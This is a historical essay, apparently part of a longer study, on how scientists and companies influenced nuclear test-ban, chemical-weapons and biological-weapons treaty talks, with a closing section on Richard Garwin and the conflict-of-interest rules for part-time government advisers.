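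By then the experts had made a policy choice. The estimate that a network of about 170 stations would leave 20 to 100 doubtful events a year was a technical finding. But by recommending only that network, and calling it "workable and effective" in the final communiqué, the experts also judged that 20 to 100 was acceptable. Fisk said afterwards that they had sought as scientists to establish the facts. That was true of most of their work, but not of their choice of a threshold.

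The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, said that the conclusions showed that supervision of a ban "would be technically possible". He offered to negotiate a treaty on the basis of the experts' report and to suspend tests for a year once talks began. According to the State Department's minutes of a policy discussion during the conference, one speaker had already warned of "severe psychological reverses" if Geneva produced an agreed monitoring system and nobody put it into effect.

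The experts had no formal power to decide anything, but their figure of 170 to 180 stations on land and sea stayed at the centre of the talks for the next three years. This is one of the clearest cases of expert influence in the early history of arms control. Fisk, a company scientist, had a large part in it, though Penney introduced the figure and the Soviet delegates had to agree to it. Another chairman would probably have faced the same choice. The report would have been different if someone in Washington had answered Fisk's question.

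### New data from Nevada

In July, while the experts were still meeting, Eisenhower was inclined to let the Atomic Energy Commission add any tests it really needed to the current series before he had to make a political decision, according to Greene's *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (1958). Seismologists measured several underground tests in Nevada that autumn, and the results undermined the Geneva report.

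The new tests suggested that Rainier had shaken the ground less than seismologists had believed. Seven of the stations that recorded it had given unusually high readings, and the original calculation had ignored three nearby stations that recorded nothing. An underground test of a given size would therefore look like a weaker earthquake, and weaker earthquakes are much more common. The first movement of the ground was also harder to read than seismologists had believed. They now thought it had to be three times as strong as the background trembling, not twice, to be reliable.

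| Estimate | Geneva, 1958 | American revision, 1959 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic magnitude of Rainier | 4.25 | 4.06 | Jacobson and Stein |
| Doubtful events a year, five kilotons or more | 20–100 | 200–1,000 | Jacobson and Stein |
| Earthquakes a year stronger than a one-kiloton test | 10,000 | 25,000 | Barth |

Carl Romney, the Air Force seismologist who led the review, put the number of doubtful events even higher, at 700 to 3,000 a year, including 100 to 600 in the Soviet Union and China, which was too many to inspect.

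According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, Fisk told senior officials that the new data, which cast doubt on his own report, were considerably more reliable than the Rainier data. By one account Eisenhower was angry, but he decided to give the findings to the Soviet Union and the public. American negotiators presented them in Geneva in January 1959. Soviet diplomats thought the Americans were backing out of a deal, and for months they refused to discuss the data.

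### The big hole

Teller made matters worse for supporters of a ban. After the Geneva conference he asked scientists at Livermore and RAND to think of ways to cheat. Some of their ideas were fanciful, such as setting off a bomb inside a container that expanded like a lung. The serious one was Albert Latter's proposal to explode the bomb in a very large underground cavity.

A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong seismic wave. In a big enough hole, the pressure spreads over so much wall that the rock bends and springs back without breaking, and the wave is much weaker. Latter calculated that it might be up to 300 times weaker. A 300-kiloton explosion, twenty times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, could then look like one of about a kiloton.

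At Geneva, Bethe had argued that this kind of muffling would not work. In January 1959 the President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of outside scientists that included Bethe, reviewed Latter's work and quickly accepted the principle. Teller had wanted the theory because he opposed the ban, but it was correct. In 1966 the United States exploded a small bomb in a salt cavity in Mississippi, and the cavity weakened the signal by a factor of about 70. That was less than the maximum in Latter's theory but still a serious problem for anyone policing a ban.

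The practical objection was that digging such a hole would be a huge job, and a country that cheated would have to do it without anyone noticing. The public could not weigh this objection for most of 1959 because the government kept the theory secret until December, partly to avoid giving the Soviet Union ideas. Meanwhile, opponents of a ban argued in public from the Nevada data. They could not mention their greater worry, so supporters could not answer it.

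The delegation had given some thought to evasion. The outline Fisk gave Dulles in June 1958 included the question of whether a 50-kiloton underground test could look like one of ten kilotons, or of one. But the conference spent little time on the question, and its report mentioned concealment only in passing.

### The same data, two national answers

In November and December 1959, Fisk and Fedorov met again with their teams of experts to discuss the new data. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998), uses the transcripts to show that the experts disagreed along national lines about nearly everything, including the quality of the standard American seismograph.

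The most important dispute was over the formula that linked the size of a bomb to the earthquake it resembled. The Americans used all the measurements and got M = 3.65 + log Y, where M is the seismic magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. The Soviet team excluded readings that it considered unreliable and got M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. The Americans therefore expected a one-kiloton bomb to produce a magnitude of 3.65, while the Soviet scientists expected 4.2. Monitors would have to distinguish such a test from 25,000 earthquakes a year by the American estimate, or from 3,000 by the Soviet one.

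Fedorov treated the 1958 report as if it were a binding agreement. He also attacked Latter, citing his book with Teller, and asked Fisk why Latter had come. The question about motive was fair, but it didn't address the theory, which Bethe, an outspoken supporter of a ban, was defending at the same meeting.

Barth found no evidence that either side's scientists argued in bad faith. The Americans had no instructions to stress disagreement, and the Soviet scientists may well have believed their own calculations. *The seismograph as a diplomatic object* (2021) is more critical, arguing that the scientists at both meetings tried to advance their governments' aims through technical discussion. The two accounts are compatible because the data were uncertain enough for an honest expert to defend either formula, and each expert's nationality predicted which one he would defend.

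### Bell, Livermore and the seismologists

Fisk's employer, Bell Laboratories, had a stake in weapons work. It belonged to the telephone company AT&T, whose manufacturing arm, Western Electric, had managed the Sandia weapons laboratory for the government since 1949. Sandia engineered the non-nuclear parts of nuclear bombs. AT&T took no fee for this, so its main gain was goodwill in Washington, which was useful to a regulated monopoly. Western Electric and Bell also had the contract for Nike Zeus, an anti-missile system designed to carry a nuclear warhead, and such defensive weapons were part of the case for more tests.

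There is little sign that anyone in 1958 raised a laboratory director's stake in testing as a concern. Officials asked what candidates thought about a ban and how the public would see them. They handled bias by balancing opinions, with Bacher on one side and Lawrence on the other, and left out both Teller and the strongest supporters of a ban. This dealt with the biases that probably mattered most, but it treated a director's stake in testing as just another opinion.

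By the National Academies committee's criteria, the value of Fisk's conflicting interest was modest, because AT&T earned most of its money from telephones. But he had wide discretion on a matter of great importance, and nobody in Washington checked the key choice before he made it. His conduct doesn't suggest bias towards Bell, since he agreed to a report that made a ban more likely, then accepted evidence that made it less likely. In the spring of 1958, Donald Quarles, a former Bell vice-president and Sandia president who had become deputy secretary of defense, argued inside the administration against stopping tests. His position was consistent with a company interest, but also with the Defense Department's usual view.

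Livermore had much more to lose from a test ban. During the pause in testing from 1958 to 1961, skills and morale at the weapons laboratories seem to have declined, according to Jacobson and Stein, who cite later testimony by the directors of Livermore and Los Alamos. But the laboratory's interest in testing did not decide everyone's opinion. Herbert York, Livermore's first director, served on Bethe's panel and later supported the 1963 treaty.

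Some of the advisers also had a less obvious interest in the research that the dispute generated. In December 1958 Killian appointed a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner to ask whether better technology or more research in seismology could rescue the network. Its members included Julius Molnar of Sandia and men from Texas Instruments and the Geotechnical Corporation, which both had business in seismic equipment. Most of the rest were academics, several of them seismologists. The panel recommended a large research programme, and in the early 1960s the Defense Department raised its spending on seismology more than thirtyfold. The advice was good, since seismologists did know too little, but people who advise a government to fund their own field have a conflict of interest whether they work for a company or a university.

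Killian wrote in *Letter From Killian to Herter* that his committee was convinced the government needed a "deeper understanding" of the technical problems in arms control before it negotiated.

### Pugwash

Scientists from the two blocs also met unofficially. The Pugwash conferences began in July 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called on scientists to discuss the danger of nuclear war. Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland industrialist with holdings in steel, coal and railways, owned the house where they met and paid the bills. Later conferences relied more on foundations and national scientific bodies, partly because Eaton's public praise for the Soviet Union had become awkward for the organisers. *Participants in Third Pugwash Conference of Nuclear Scientists* (1958) lists guests from both blocs at a meeting in Austria that September, weeks after the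 Geneva experts had finished.

Pugwash's best-known contribution to the test ban came in September 1962, when American and Soviet scientists at its London conference proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, soon nicknamed "black boxes". Each would record ground motion without a crew, and an international body would collect the records and check the seals. This addressed Soviet fears that foreign staff would spy and American fears that Soviet staff would tamper with the instruments. With these records, fewer doubtful events would need inspection.

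In December Khrushchev offered three such stations and two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted eight to ten inspections, later seven, and the talks stalled over the difference. Khrushchev believed an American ambassador had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough, which the ambassador denied.

American critics had long suspected that Moscow was using Pugwash, and Eaton's Lenin Peace Prize of 1960 added to the suspicion. In 1961 the staff of the Senate's internal security subcommittee published an analysis that treated the conferences as a vehicle for Soviet propaganda. Their suspicion was reasonable, since Soviet scientists needed official permission to travel and rarely contradicted their government, which made their signatures weak evidence of independent opinion. But the proposals they were allowed to support gave some indication of what Moscow might accept,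 as Khrushchev's December offer showed.

There is also little sign that the Western scientists took Moscow's line on the central dispute, inspection, which Moscow was trying to get dropped as an issue. Bevard (1962), in *Faculty Group Speaks On Consequences Of Pugwash Conference*, a report in Harvard's student newspaper, says that participants in the September meeting still named inspection as the main obstacle to a test ban.

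### The treaty of 1963

By 1962 the scientific evidence had shifted again, this time in favour of a ban. Using better records, American seismologists cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes equivalent to about two kilotons or more from 600 a year to 170. Instruments in deep holes also proved five to ten times as sensitive as those on the surface. Negotiators had treated these two numbers as fixed, but both had now changed twice in four years. But the Soviet Union had resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States had followed, and the governments still could not agree on inspections.

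In August 1963, American, British and Soviet ministers signed a treaty in Moscow that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It still allowed underground tests, which had been the obstacle to agreement. The treaty needed no foreign monitoring stations or inspectors, because each government could rely on its own instruments.

The partial test ban did not depend on the Geneva network, and the pressures that helped bring it about had little to do with seismology. Officials in Washington had considered a pause limited to atmospheric tests in August 1958, and in 1959 Eisenhower offered to ban them, but Khrushchev refused. Barth credits the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 with making Kennedy and Khrushchev try harder to reach an agreement, and public alarm about fallout had also grown.

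Teller testified against the treaty in the Senate, while Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, supported it. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The treaty did not harm Livermore for long, because the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after 1963, underground.

Scientists can claim some of the credit for the treaty. Bethe's panel helped persuade the Eisenhower administration to treat a test ban as a goal of its own, and the conference helped make possible a pause in American, British and Soviet testing that lasted almost three years. The experts of 1958 also showed which tests were easy to detect and which were hard, and the treaty's main boundary, between tests in the open air and tests underground, closely follows that division.

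## Chemical and drug companies in weapons-treaty talks, from the 1980s to 2001

Ordinary factories can make chemical and biological weapons. Thiodiglycol, a solvent used in ballpoint ink, can be turned into mustard gas in a single step, and a vaccine plant can grow germs for a weapon. Negotiators of the nuclear test ban argued about how to detect a test from far away, but to check a ban on chemical and biological weapons, governments have to send inspectors into private plants, where they may see trade secrets.

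Chemical companies helped write the inspection rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which was negotiated in Geneva, opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997. From 1995, other negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, which had none. Drug companies opposed many of the proposed inspections. The negotiations failed when the United States rejected the draft in July 2001.

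### How chemical companies came to support a ban

American chemical companies were slow to support a ban on chemical weapons. Some made poison gas in the First World War, and the industry lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned its use. The Vietnam War changed their attitude, because the outcry over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange taught them how badly military work could damage their reputations. In 1984 Monsanto agreed to pay about $83 million, the largest share of a settlement with veterans over Agent Orange.

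The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose 180 members owned more than 90 percent of American chemical capacity, began to support a worldwide ban on chemical weapons in 1978. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, gives three reasons. The members no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would not reduce their sales. They preferred helping to shape the treaty to having to comply with a bad one. They also expected good publicity from supporting a ban and very bad publicity from opposing it.

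That same year, American negotiators invited the association to advise them (Tucker, 1998, *Strengthening the BWC*). From the late 1980s, Will Carpenter, a vice-president in Monsanto's agricultural business, did most of this work. He chaired the CMA's Chemical Weapons Work Group, in which senior executives from ten large companies regularly met American officials to discuss open questions in the treaty.

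None of these executives had a vote in Geneva, and they spoke openly for their companies. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's printed record of Carpenter's May 1992 testimony, *Chemical Weapons Ban Negotiation Issues* (1992), listed both his posts. The negotiators wanted to know what companies could accept, so recusal would have defeated the purpose of consulting the executives.

### Canberra and the trial inspections

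Chemical makers in different countries still disagreed about inspections in the late 1980s. In September 1989 the Australian government brought them together with diplomats in Canberra, at the Government-Industry Conference against Chemical Weapons. The industry representatives among the roughly 400 delegates represented about 95 percent of world production capacity. Trade associations from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Western Europe promised to work with governments for a global ban on chemical weapons.

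An Australian industry delegate told reporters that the world's chemical industry had never before made a joint statement on anything, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. The last holdouts were developing countries, which feared that a ban would slow their economic growth. The statement required little of its supporters. Iran and Iraq, which had accused each other of gas attacks, both supported it, while Libya and Syria stayed away.

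The Canberra conference's more lasting result was an industry forum that met regularly in Geneva and gave the negotiators practical advice. The conference was only one of several things moving the talks along. Australian Prime Minister Hawke (1989) counted three significant advances in about a week, the latest being President George H. W. Bush's proposals for eliminating stockpiles. Iraq's use of gas against Iran and the end of the Cold War probably did more than any company to make governments want a treaty.

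Governments also held trial inspections, including one that American officials ran at a working chemical plant in early 1989. Fred Webber, the CMA's president, later told the Senate that industry had put the rules to "live-fire tests over and over again". His testimony appears in *Industry, business support CWC*, from the Federation of American Scientists, which favoured the treaty.

The Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin reported that during practice inspections, inspectors usually became more suspicious and demanded more access when the host kept them out of part of a site. One remedy was random selective access, in which inspectors see a limited number of places that they pick at random.

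### What the companies changed in the text

The chemical industry's clearest influence on the treaty was to make it stricter. Early drafts concentrated routine inspections on plants that made listed chemicals. In June 1991 the CMA and its foreign counterparts proposed random inspections of every plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients. The negotiators then widened the inspections considerably, though less than the companies had suggested. The American government liked the idea at first, but then realised that routine inspectors might enter sensitive military sites. Some developing countries also wanted a narrower rule, to protect their young chemical industries.

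The proposal suited the companies that made it. Most plants making the listed chemicals were in Western countries, so a wider rule would send inspectors to more of the companies' foreign competitors and make a visit to any one plant less likely. It would also make cheating riskier. In return, the companies wanted inspection procedures that protected their business secrets.

The treaty sorts chemicals into lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. Schedule 1 covers warfare agents such as sarin, which have almost no commercial use, and production of as little as 100 grams a year must appear in a country's reports. The limits for other chemicals rise with their commercial use, as the Office of Technology Assessment's summary shows:

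| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Other organic chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Thiodiglycol | Phosgene | Many ordinary products |
| Yearly output that a plant must report | 1 kg to 1 tonne | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |
| Yearly output that opens a plant to routine inspection | 10 kg to 10 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Notice before an inspection | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
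| Maximum length | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

Company specialists knew what ordinary plants make and in what quantities, and the quantity limits on the lists exempt most small users. It is hard to credit the companies with any particular limit, though, because diplomats and military chemists also worked on the lists.

The Office of Technology Assessment credits the industry forum with several provisions that protect trade secrets by limiting how intrusive inspections can be. The most important protection is managed access, in which inspectors and their hosts negotiate how much of a sensitive area the inspectors will see. Managers may switch off computers, lock up documents, drape cloth over equipment and specify where inspectors can take samples. In exchange, the hosts must make "every reasonable effort" to answer the inspectors' questions in another way.

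Some of the evidence for industry's influence comes from people with a stake in the matter. Carpenter sat on the study's advisory panel, alongside independent scientists and arms control scholars, and its reviewers included staff from Du Pont, Dow and the CMA. Tucker also worked on the study, so his later article is not independent confirmation. According to the study, military secrets caused much more trouble in the talks than trade secrets did. Governments would probably have wanted some kind of managed access even without the chemical industry's involvement, but the procedures for commercial plants would have been different.

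### The Senate vote of 1997

Industry's support carried weight in Washington partly because it was unexpected. A senior CMA executive complained that senators always acted surprised that the chemical industry supported the treaty (Remillard, 1997, *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*).

Opponents said that inspections would burden American business. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* warned that even farms using certain fertilisers or pesticides might be inspected. The owner of a Californian manufacturing company and the president of the United States Business and Industrial Council testified against the treaty at a Senate hearing on 15 April, published as *Chemical Weapons Convention*. But it was difficult to argue that the treaty would ruin chemical companies while their own association was asking for its approval. FAS's *Industry strongly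 supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* also listed the associations of smaller chemical makers, drug companies and biotechnology firms as supporters.

By then the companies had a strong financial reason to want the Senate to approve the treaty. It restricted exports of some chemicals to countries that stayed out, so American firms would have lost customers if the Senate had refused. Webber wrote to senators that the industry exported $60 billion a year and stood to lose "hundreds of millions in overseas sales", according to FAS's *Business backs the CWC*.

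On 24 April 1997 the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. Tucker calls the industry's endorsement crucial. He may be right, given the small margin, but other endorsements also mattered, especially those of the former Republican leader Bob Dole and, on the last day, his successor Trent Lott. *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2012) stresses that campaigners outside industry had also worked for a ban since the 1970s.

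### Exemptions and thin coverage

Critics say the treaty's inspections are too easy to limit. Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* urged Congress not to weaken them, but the American law that put the treaty into effect in 1998 weakened them in three ways. It lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, forbids inspectors to take samples abroad, and excuses some companies from reporting chemicals in weak mixtures. The right of refusal protects the government more than companies, while the rule on samples protects both and is a precedent any other country can cite.

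Another complaint is that inspectors visit only a small share of the plants in the last column of the table each year. Many of these plants can switch quickly between products, which makes them attractive to a government that wants to cheat. Tucker made this point in a 2007 article, which the Arms Control Association's *The 2008 Chemical Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2008) reprints along with an interview with the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspection body.

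Governments share the blame for this, since in 1991 the companies had asked for wider coverage than governments would accept, and governments set the OPCW's budget and the number of inspections. The inspectors have also had a large success, confirming by July 2023 the destruction of every chemical weapon stockpile that a member country had declared. Governments committed the worst known violations since 1997, as in Syria, and better inspections of commercial plants would probably not have prevented them. In CISSM's *The Unravelling of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg accuses Russia of open disregard for the treaty.

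The industry still defends the limits it negotiated. The International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA) wants the OPCW to show more clearly how its work on chemical safety and security relates to the treaty. The ICCA objects, among other things, that such work can imply the industry is fundamentally unsafe.

### What drug companies objected to

The negotiators who began work on the BWC in 1995 wanted a protocol, a binding addition to the treaty, under which countries would declare their relevant laboratories and plants. Inspectors would visit some of these and could also carry out challenge inspections at sites that another country suspected. According to the CBW Conventions Bulletin (2001), the aim was to make governments less sure that they could hide a forbidden programme.

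The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), which represented the largest American drug companies, endorsed the BWC's goals in May 1996. In its white paper, PhRMA accepted much less inspection than the chemical companies had. It rejected visits to declared plants and would allow only challenge inspections, and only if three-quarters of a governing council found probable cause to suspect a violation. It also wanted the inspected company to have the final say on what counted as a trade secret.

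Drug companies had more confidential information to protect than makers of bulk chemicals. One estimate valued the DNA sequences in the microbe that makes human insulin at more than $1 billion. Companies also worried about their reputations. Gillian Woollett of PhRMA argued that an unfounded allegation could do serious damage, so a country should need a legitimate case even to request a visit to clear up an error in a declaration. Her *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests* (1998) sets out the companies' position at greater length.

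In February 1994 Russian officials visited a Pfizer site in Indiana under an agreement by which the United States, Britain and Russia opened sites to one another. The State Department handled the visit poorly, and the industry came away more suspicious of foreign inspectors. Russian hosts kept American and British teams out of key areas on their own visits. British officials who practised inspections at commercial sites at home were more optimistic that secrets could be protected. A 1999 American bill proposed trial visits to industry, but little came of it, so the two sides in Washington kept arguing without much evidence from American plants.

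### The argument inside Washington

For three years the American delegation had no agreed negotiating position. The Defense, Energy and Commerce departments wanted limited inspections, while the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates policy for the president, wanted more intrusive ones. In September 1997 PhRMA met the council's staff and insisted that the government adopt a position that protected its members' secrets.

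A confrontation with Iraq over suspected germ weapons finally forced a compromise, which President Clinton announced in January 1998. The government ruled out random visits and said that a majority of the governing council would have to approve any challenge inspection. Both points were much closer to PhRMA's wishes than to those of most European governments. Yet according to Tucker, officials did not consult PhRMA while working out the new position, and the three departments had wanted a similar result for their own reasons. PhRMA therefore seems to have agreed with the policy rather than influenced it.

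Relations did not improve quickly. Industry groups later asked the delegation to withdraw an inspection paper and offered to help write a better one. The trade journalist Lisa Seachrist reported that they heard nothing for six weeks and that the delegation then presented the paper anyway. There was some progress around 2000, when FAS and PhRMA wrote a joint paper that treated the chemical treaty's rules on managed access as a possible model, with changes to suit biology.

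### Why the United States rejected the draft

On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft Biological Weapons Protocol and that no change would fix it. According to *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), published by USINFO, the State Department's information service, he argued that the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and that they kept changing. Countries would in effect declare a nearly random selection of their sites, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those. He added that most visits would take place in countries that were unlikely to cheat.

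Mahley thought the visits could do harm as well. They might expose American research on defence against germ weapons, the largest such programme that any participant had described. Even from a plant's capacity or layout, a competitor could learn something about its market and costs. He also objected to some delegations' demands to end export controls.

Reporters asked Mahley that day whether drug companies had lobbied the US government into its decision. He denied it, but granted that the cost to the industry was "a component" (USINFO, *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). He said the government had considered the BWC impossible to verify since 1991, and that he had raised the same problems under the previous administration.

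An official would be unlikely to admit that a lobby had made his policy, but other evidence supports Mahley. About six weeks later, the New York Times revealed several secret biodefence projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment. Agencies with such projects had a strong reason to dislike declarations and visits, whatever drug companies thought.

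Supporters of the protocol thought Mahley was asking too much of it. James Leonard, a former American disarmament ambassador, told a House subcommittee two weeks before the rejection that the country would be safer with the protocol, despite its flaws (extracts in USINFO 2001). An article from the Arms Control Association argued that the text already gave Washington what it had called critical. Inspectors could sometimes detect cheating. In Iraq in the 1990s, United Nations teams checked records and found that the government could not account for 17 tons of imported material for growing bacteria. But those teams had powers that no country would accept in a negotiated treaty.

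Whitehair and Brugger reported that the talks collapsed after Mahley's speech, but they were already in trouble. Some of the more hard-line developing countries were no more eager for a protocol than the United States was, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress*. Drug companies probably did more to weaken the draft than to defeat it. Their demands for managed access and fewer visits made inspections less likely to find anything, which gave officials who already doubted the protocol another reason to reject it.

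### Why the outcomes differed

The chemical companies had more to gain from a treaty than the drug companies did. They had a reputation to repair and, later, export markets to keep. Drug companies had no comparable scandal, and a protocol would have brought them few customers. PhRMA's support for the chemical treaty in 1997 suggests that its members were not simply hostile to arms control.

Tucker puts more weight on timing. The CMA had been advising American negotiators for about fifteen years when the chemical treaty opened for signature, whereas officials largely shut PhRMA out of the first three years of the biological talks. Early consultation did build trust, but the CMA already had its own reasons to favour a ban in 1978, and an earlier invitation probably would not have given drug companies similar ones.

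Unity within an industry explains less than one might expect. The chemical associations became more effective once they spoke together at Canberra and in Geneva, but the main American drug and biotechnology groups were also fairly united in opposing routine visits, while the government they were lobbying was divided.

The largest difference was probably technical. An army needs tonnes of mustard gas or sarin, and making the ingredients takes corrosion-resistant equipment that inspectors can recognise. But a few kilograms of dried anthrax would be enough for a weapon, and a 50-litre fermenter could produce that in weeks. Makers of botulinum vaccine must first produce a large amount of the toxin, and they neutralise it only late in the process. Until then their work looks much like a weapons maker's, so an inspector would have to judge what they intended. The same difficulty had put the consultants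 of 1946 off inspecting plutonium plants.

Trial inspections might have shown how serious that difficulty was in practice, though closer cooperation with drug companies would not have removed it. After the talks collapsed, CSIS, a Washington research institute, asked more than a dozen senior scientists and managers from the industry to plan such inspections, and cited the chemical companies' work as a model.

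## Richard Garwin of IBM and the rules for part-time advisers in Washington

Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, advised American officials for about forty years, mostly on weapons and arms control, while IBM paid his salary. The officials asked him for his own opinion, whereas the chemical executives who advised treaty negotiators spoke openly for their companies. The rules that govern such part-time advisers date from the early 1960s, when Garwin was serving on the president's main scientific committee.

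### A third of his working time

Garwin studied under the physicist Enrico Fermi in Chicago. As a summer consultant at Los Alamos, he designed the device the United States used in its first full-scale hydrogen bomb test, in November 1952. He joined IBM the next month. Garwin (2021), in *A Fireside Chat with Dick Garwin*, recalls asking for a clause in his contract that let him spend a third of his IBM time on government work. IBM paid his salary and travel during that time, he gave IBM whatever the government paid him, and the company learned nothing about what he did. An article from the physics organisation AIP adds that IBM insisted on not knowing. Counting weekends and holidays, the work took up about half his time.

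In late 1958, Garwin went to Geneva with the American delegation to a conference on preventing surprise attack, a few months after the test-ban experts had met there. From 1962 to 1965 and again from 1969 to 1972, he served on the President's Science Advisory Committee, which in 1959 had reviewed Latter's theory of hiding tests in large cavities. Its members could make any recommendation but had no power to make decisions. The committee met for two days a month, as did each of the two panels he chaired, one on military aircraft and one on naval warfare.

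IBM had a stake in some of this work. It had built the computers for the air-defence network of the 1950s, sold large machines to the weapons laboratories and made navigation and bombing computers for military aircraft. In 1965 and 1966 Garwin also ran IBM's applied research, including all its work on integrated circuits and computer memory. The secrecy clause kept IBM from steering him or profiting from what he learned, but he could still know what would be good for IBM. He also consulted for Avco and Convair, according to the oral history *Richard Garwin* (Aaserud, 1986). Both were military contractors, so these ties may have created a more direct conflict of interest than his main job did.

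### Satellites that radioed their pictures

Garwin's clearest effect on policy probably came through his work on spy satellites. The early ones took photographs on film and dropped it to earth in capsules, so the pictures could take days or weeks to reach analysts. In August 1968, film showing Soviet preparations to invade Czechoslovakia arrived after the invasion. Garwin had been working since the mid-1960s on satellites that would record images electronically and send them down by radio.

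In 1971 the Air Force preferred a stopgap that would still use film but scan it in orbit. Garwin belonged to a group of outside scientists, led by Polaroid founder Edwin Land, that urged President Nixon to go straight to the electronic system. Nixon chose it that September, and the first of the new satellites was launched in December 1976. They let officials watch a crisis almost as it happened and made it easier to check whether the Soviet Union was keeping arms agreements.

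Garwin claims "very substantial specific impact" on these satellites, and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs them, named him in 2000 as one of the ten founders of its field. The CIA was already developing the technology, and Land had better access to Nixon, so the United States would probably have built the satellites without Garwin, perhaps some years later. Garwin's advice also suited IBM, because digital pictures need computers. There is no sign that this swayed him, and Land gave the same advice even though he had made his fortune from film.

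Garwin also worked with Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, on coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, according to the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Richard Garwin* (2004). Kennedy ordered the locks in 1962, but weapons laboratories and members of Congress had also pressed for them, so Garwin's influence on the decision is hard to judge.

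### Kennedy's rules of 1962 and 1963

In 1961 Kennedy warned that the constant flow of people between business, universities and government, along with the use of part-time consultants, had "gravely multiplied the risk of conflicts of interest". His memorandum to all departments of 9 February 1962, *Preventing Conflicts of Interest on the Part of Advisers and Consultants*, set out rules for these consultants. Kennedy thought it would be safest not to appoint anyone who worked for a large government contractor, but highly technical fields often had very few experts, and many worked for contractors.

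He therefore told departments to appoint these people and manage their conflicts of interest. Advisers had to list their employers and significant financial interests, though not the amounts. They could not give advice that would have a "direct and predictable effect" on a company that employed them or in which they had a financial interest, and above all they could not judge its bids for contracts. They could still give general advice if it gave no particular company an advantage. Under these rules Garwin could say whether the Navy needed a new kind of ship, but not which company should supply its computers.

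Kennedy also tried to limit what companies could gain from having an employee advise the government. He told agencies to give every company in an industry the same information that the adviser received, and to discourage companies from proposing their own people. He distinguished advisers from representatives, who speak for a firm or an industry and are not covered by the conflict-of-interest laws. The chemical executives of the 1980s fit his description of representatives.

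In April the President's Science Advisory Committee (1962) sent its consultants the memorandum and asked for their lists. The rules did little about interests shared by a whole industry, because advice that helped every computer maker equally gave none of them an advantage over the others.

Congress rewrote the conflict-of-interest laws later in 1962, and the new statute took effect in January 1963. Kennedy (1963), in *Memorandum on Conflicts of Interest and Ethical Standards of Conduct*, told departments to make full use of the parts that made it easier to hire outside experts. The main one created the category of "special government employee", a person appointed, with or without pay, to temporary duties lasting no more than 130 days in any 365. Walter, in *Government Ethics Regulations*, a legal memo for a federal review board, explains that some ethics rules for full-time officials apply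 to special employees only in part or not at all.

The exemption that mattered most to people like Garwin allows a special government employee to accept a private salary for doing government work, which a full-time official may not do. Half a working year is about 125 days, so if all of Garwin's government work counted towards the limit, he was close to it.

### The supersonic airliner

The best-known dispute of Garwin's career was over a supersonic airliner and had little to do with IBM. In 1963 Kennedy committed the government to paying for the plane, which was meant to compete with Concorde, then being developed by Britain and France. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of the 1974 book *Advice and Dissent* by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, describes what followed in detail but openly sides with the scientists who opposed the plane.

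Kennedy had asked for an aircraft of 350,000 pounds, but by 1969 Boeing's design weighed 750,000. While accelerating, the plane would produce a sonic boom, a shock wave that people on the ground hear as an explosion, of 3.5 pounds per square foot. Kennedy's proposal had compared a boom of 2.5 pounds per square foot to thunder at close range.

Nixon ordered two reviews soon after he took office in January 1969. A committee of senior officials, including his science adviser, Lee DuBridge, supervised one. Its panels doubted that the plane would cover its costs and expected a very high percentage of people under its sonic boom to find it intolerable. Garwin chaired the panel of outside experts that carried out the other review. His publication list at the Federation of American Scientists dates the panel's report to 30 March. The panel recommended that the government end the contracts and withdraw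 its support.

In September Nixon went ahead anyway, saying that he wanted the country "to continue to lead the world in air transport". His administration tried to keep both reviews confidential. Representative Henry Reuss got the officials' papers released that autumn, but the Garwin report stayed secret. Congress still approved the money by about the usual wide margin.

In the spring of 1970 Senator William Proxmire, an opponent of the plane, asked the officials who had reviewed it whether they had changed their minds. Only DuBridge said he had. A year earlier he had written that the government should not subsidise a device with neither commercial appeal nor public acceptance. DuBridge, who told Congressman Sidney Yates "I am a soldier," now shared the president's faith that industry would solve the problems.

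### Garwin testifies

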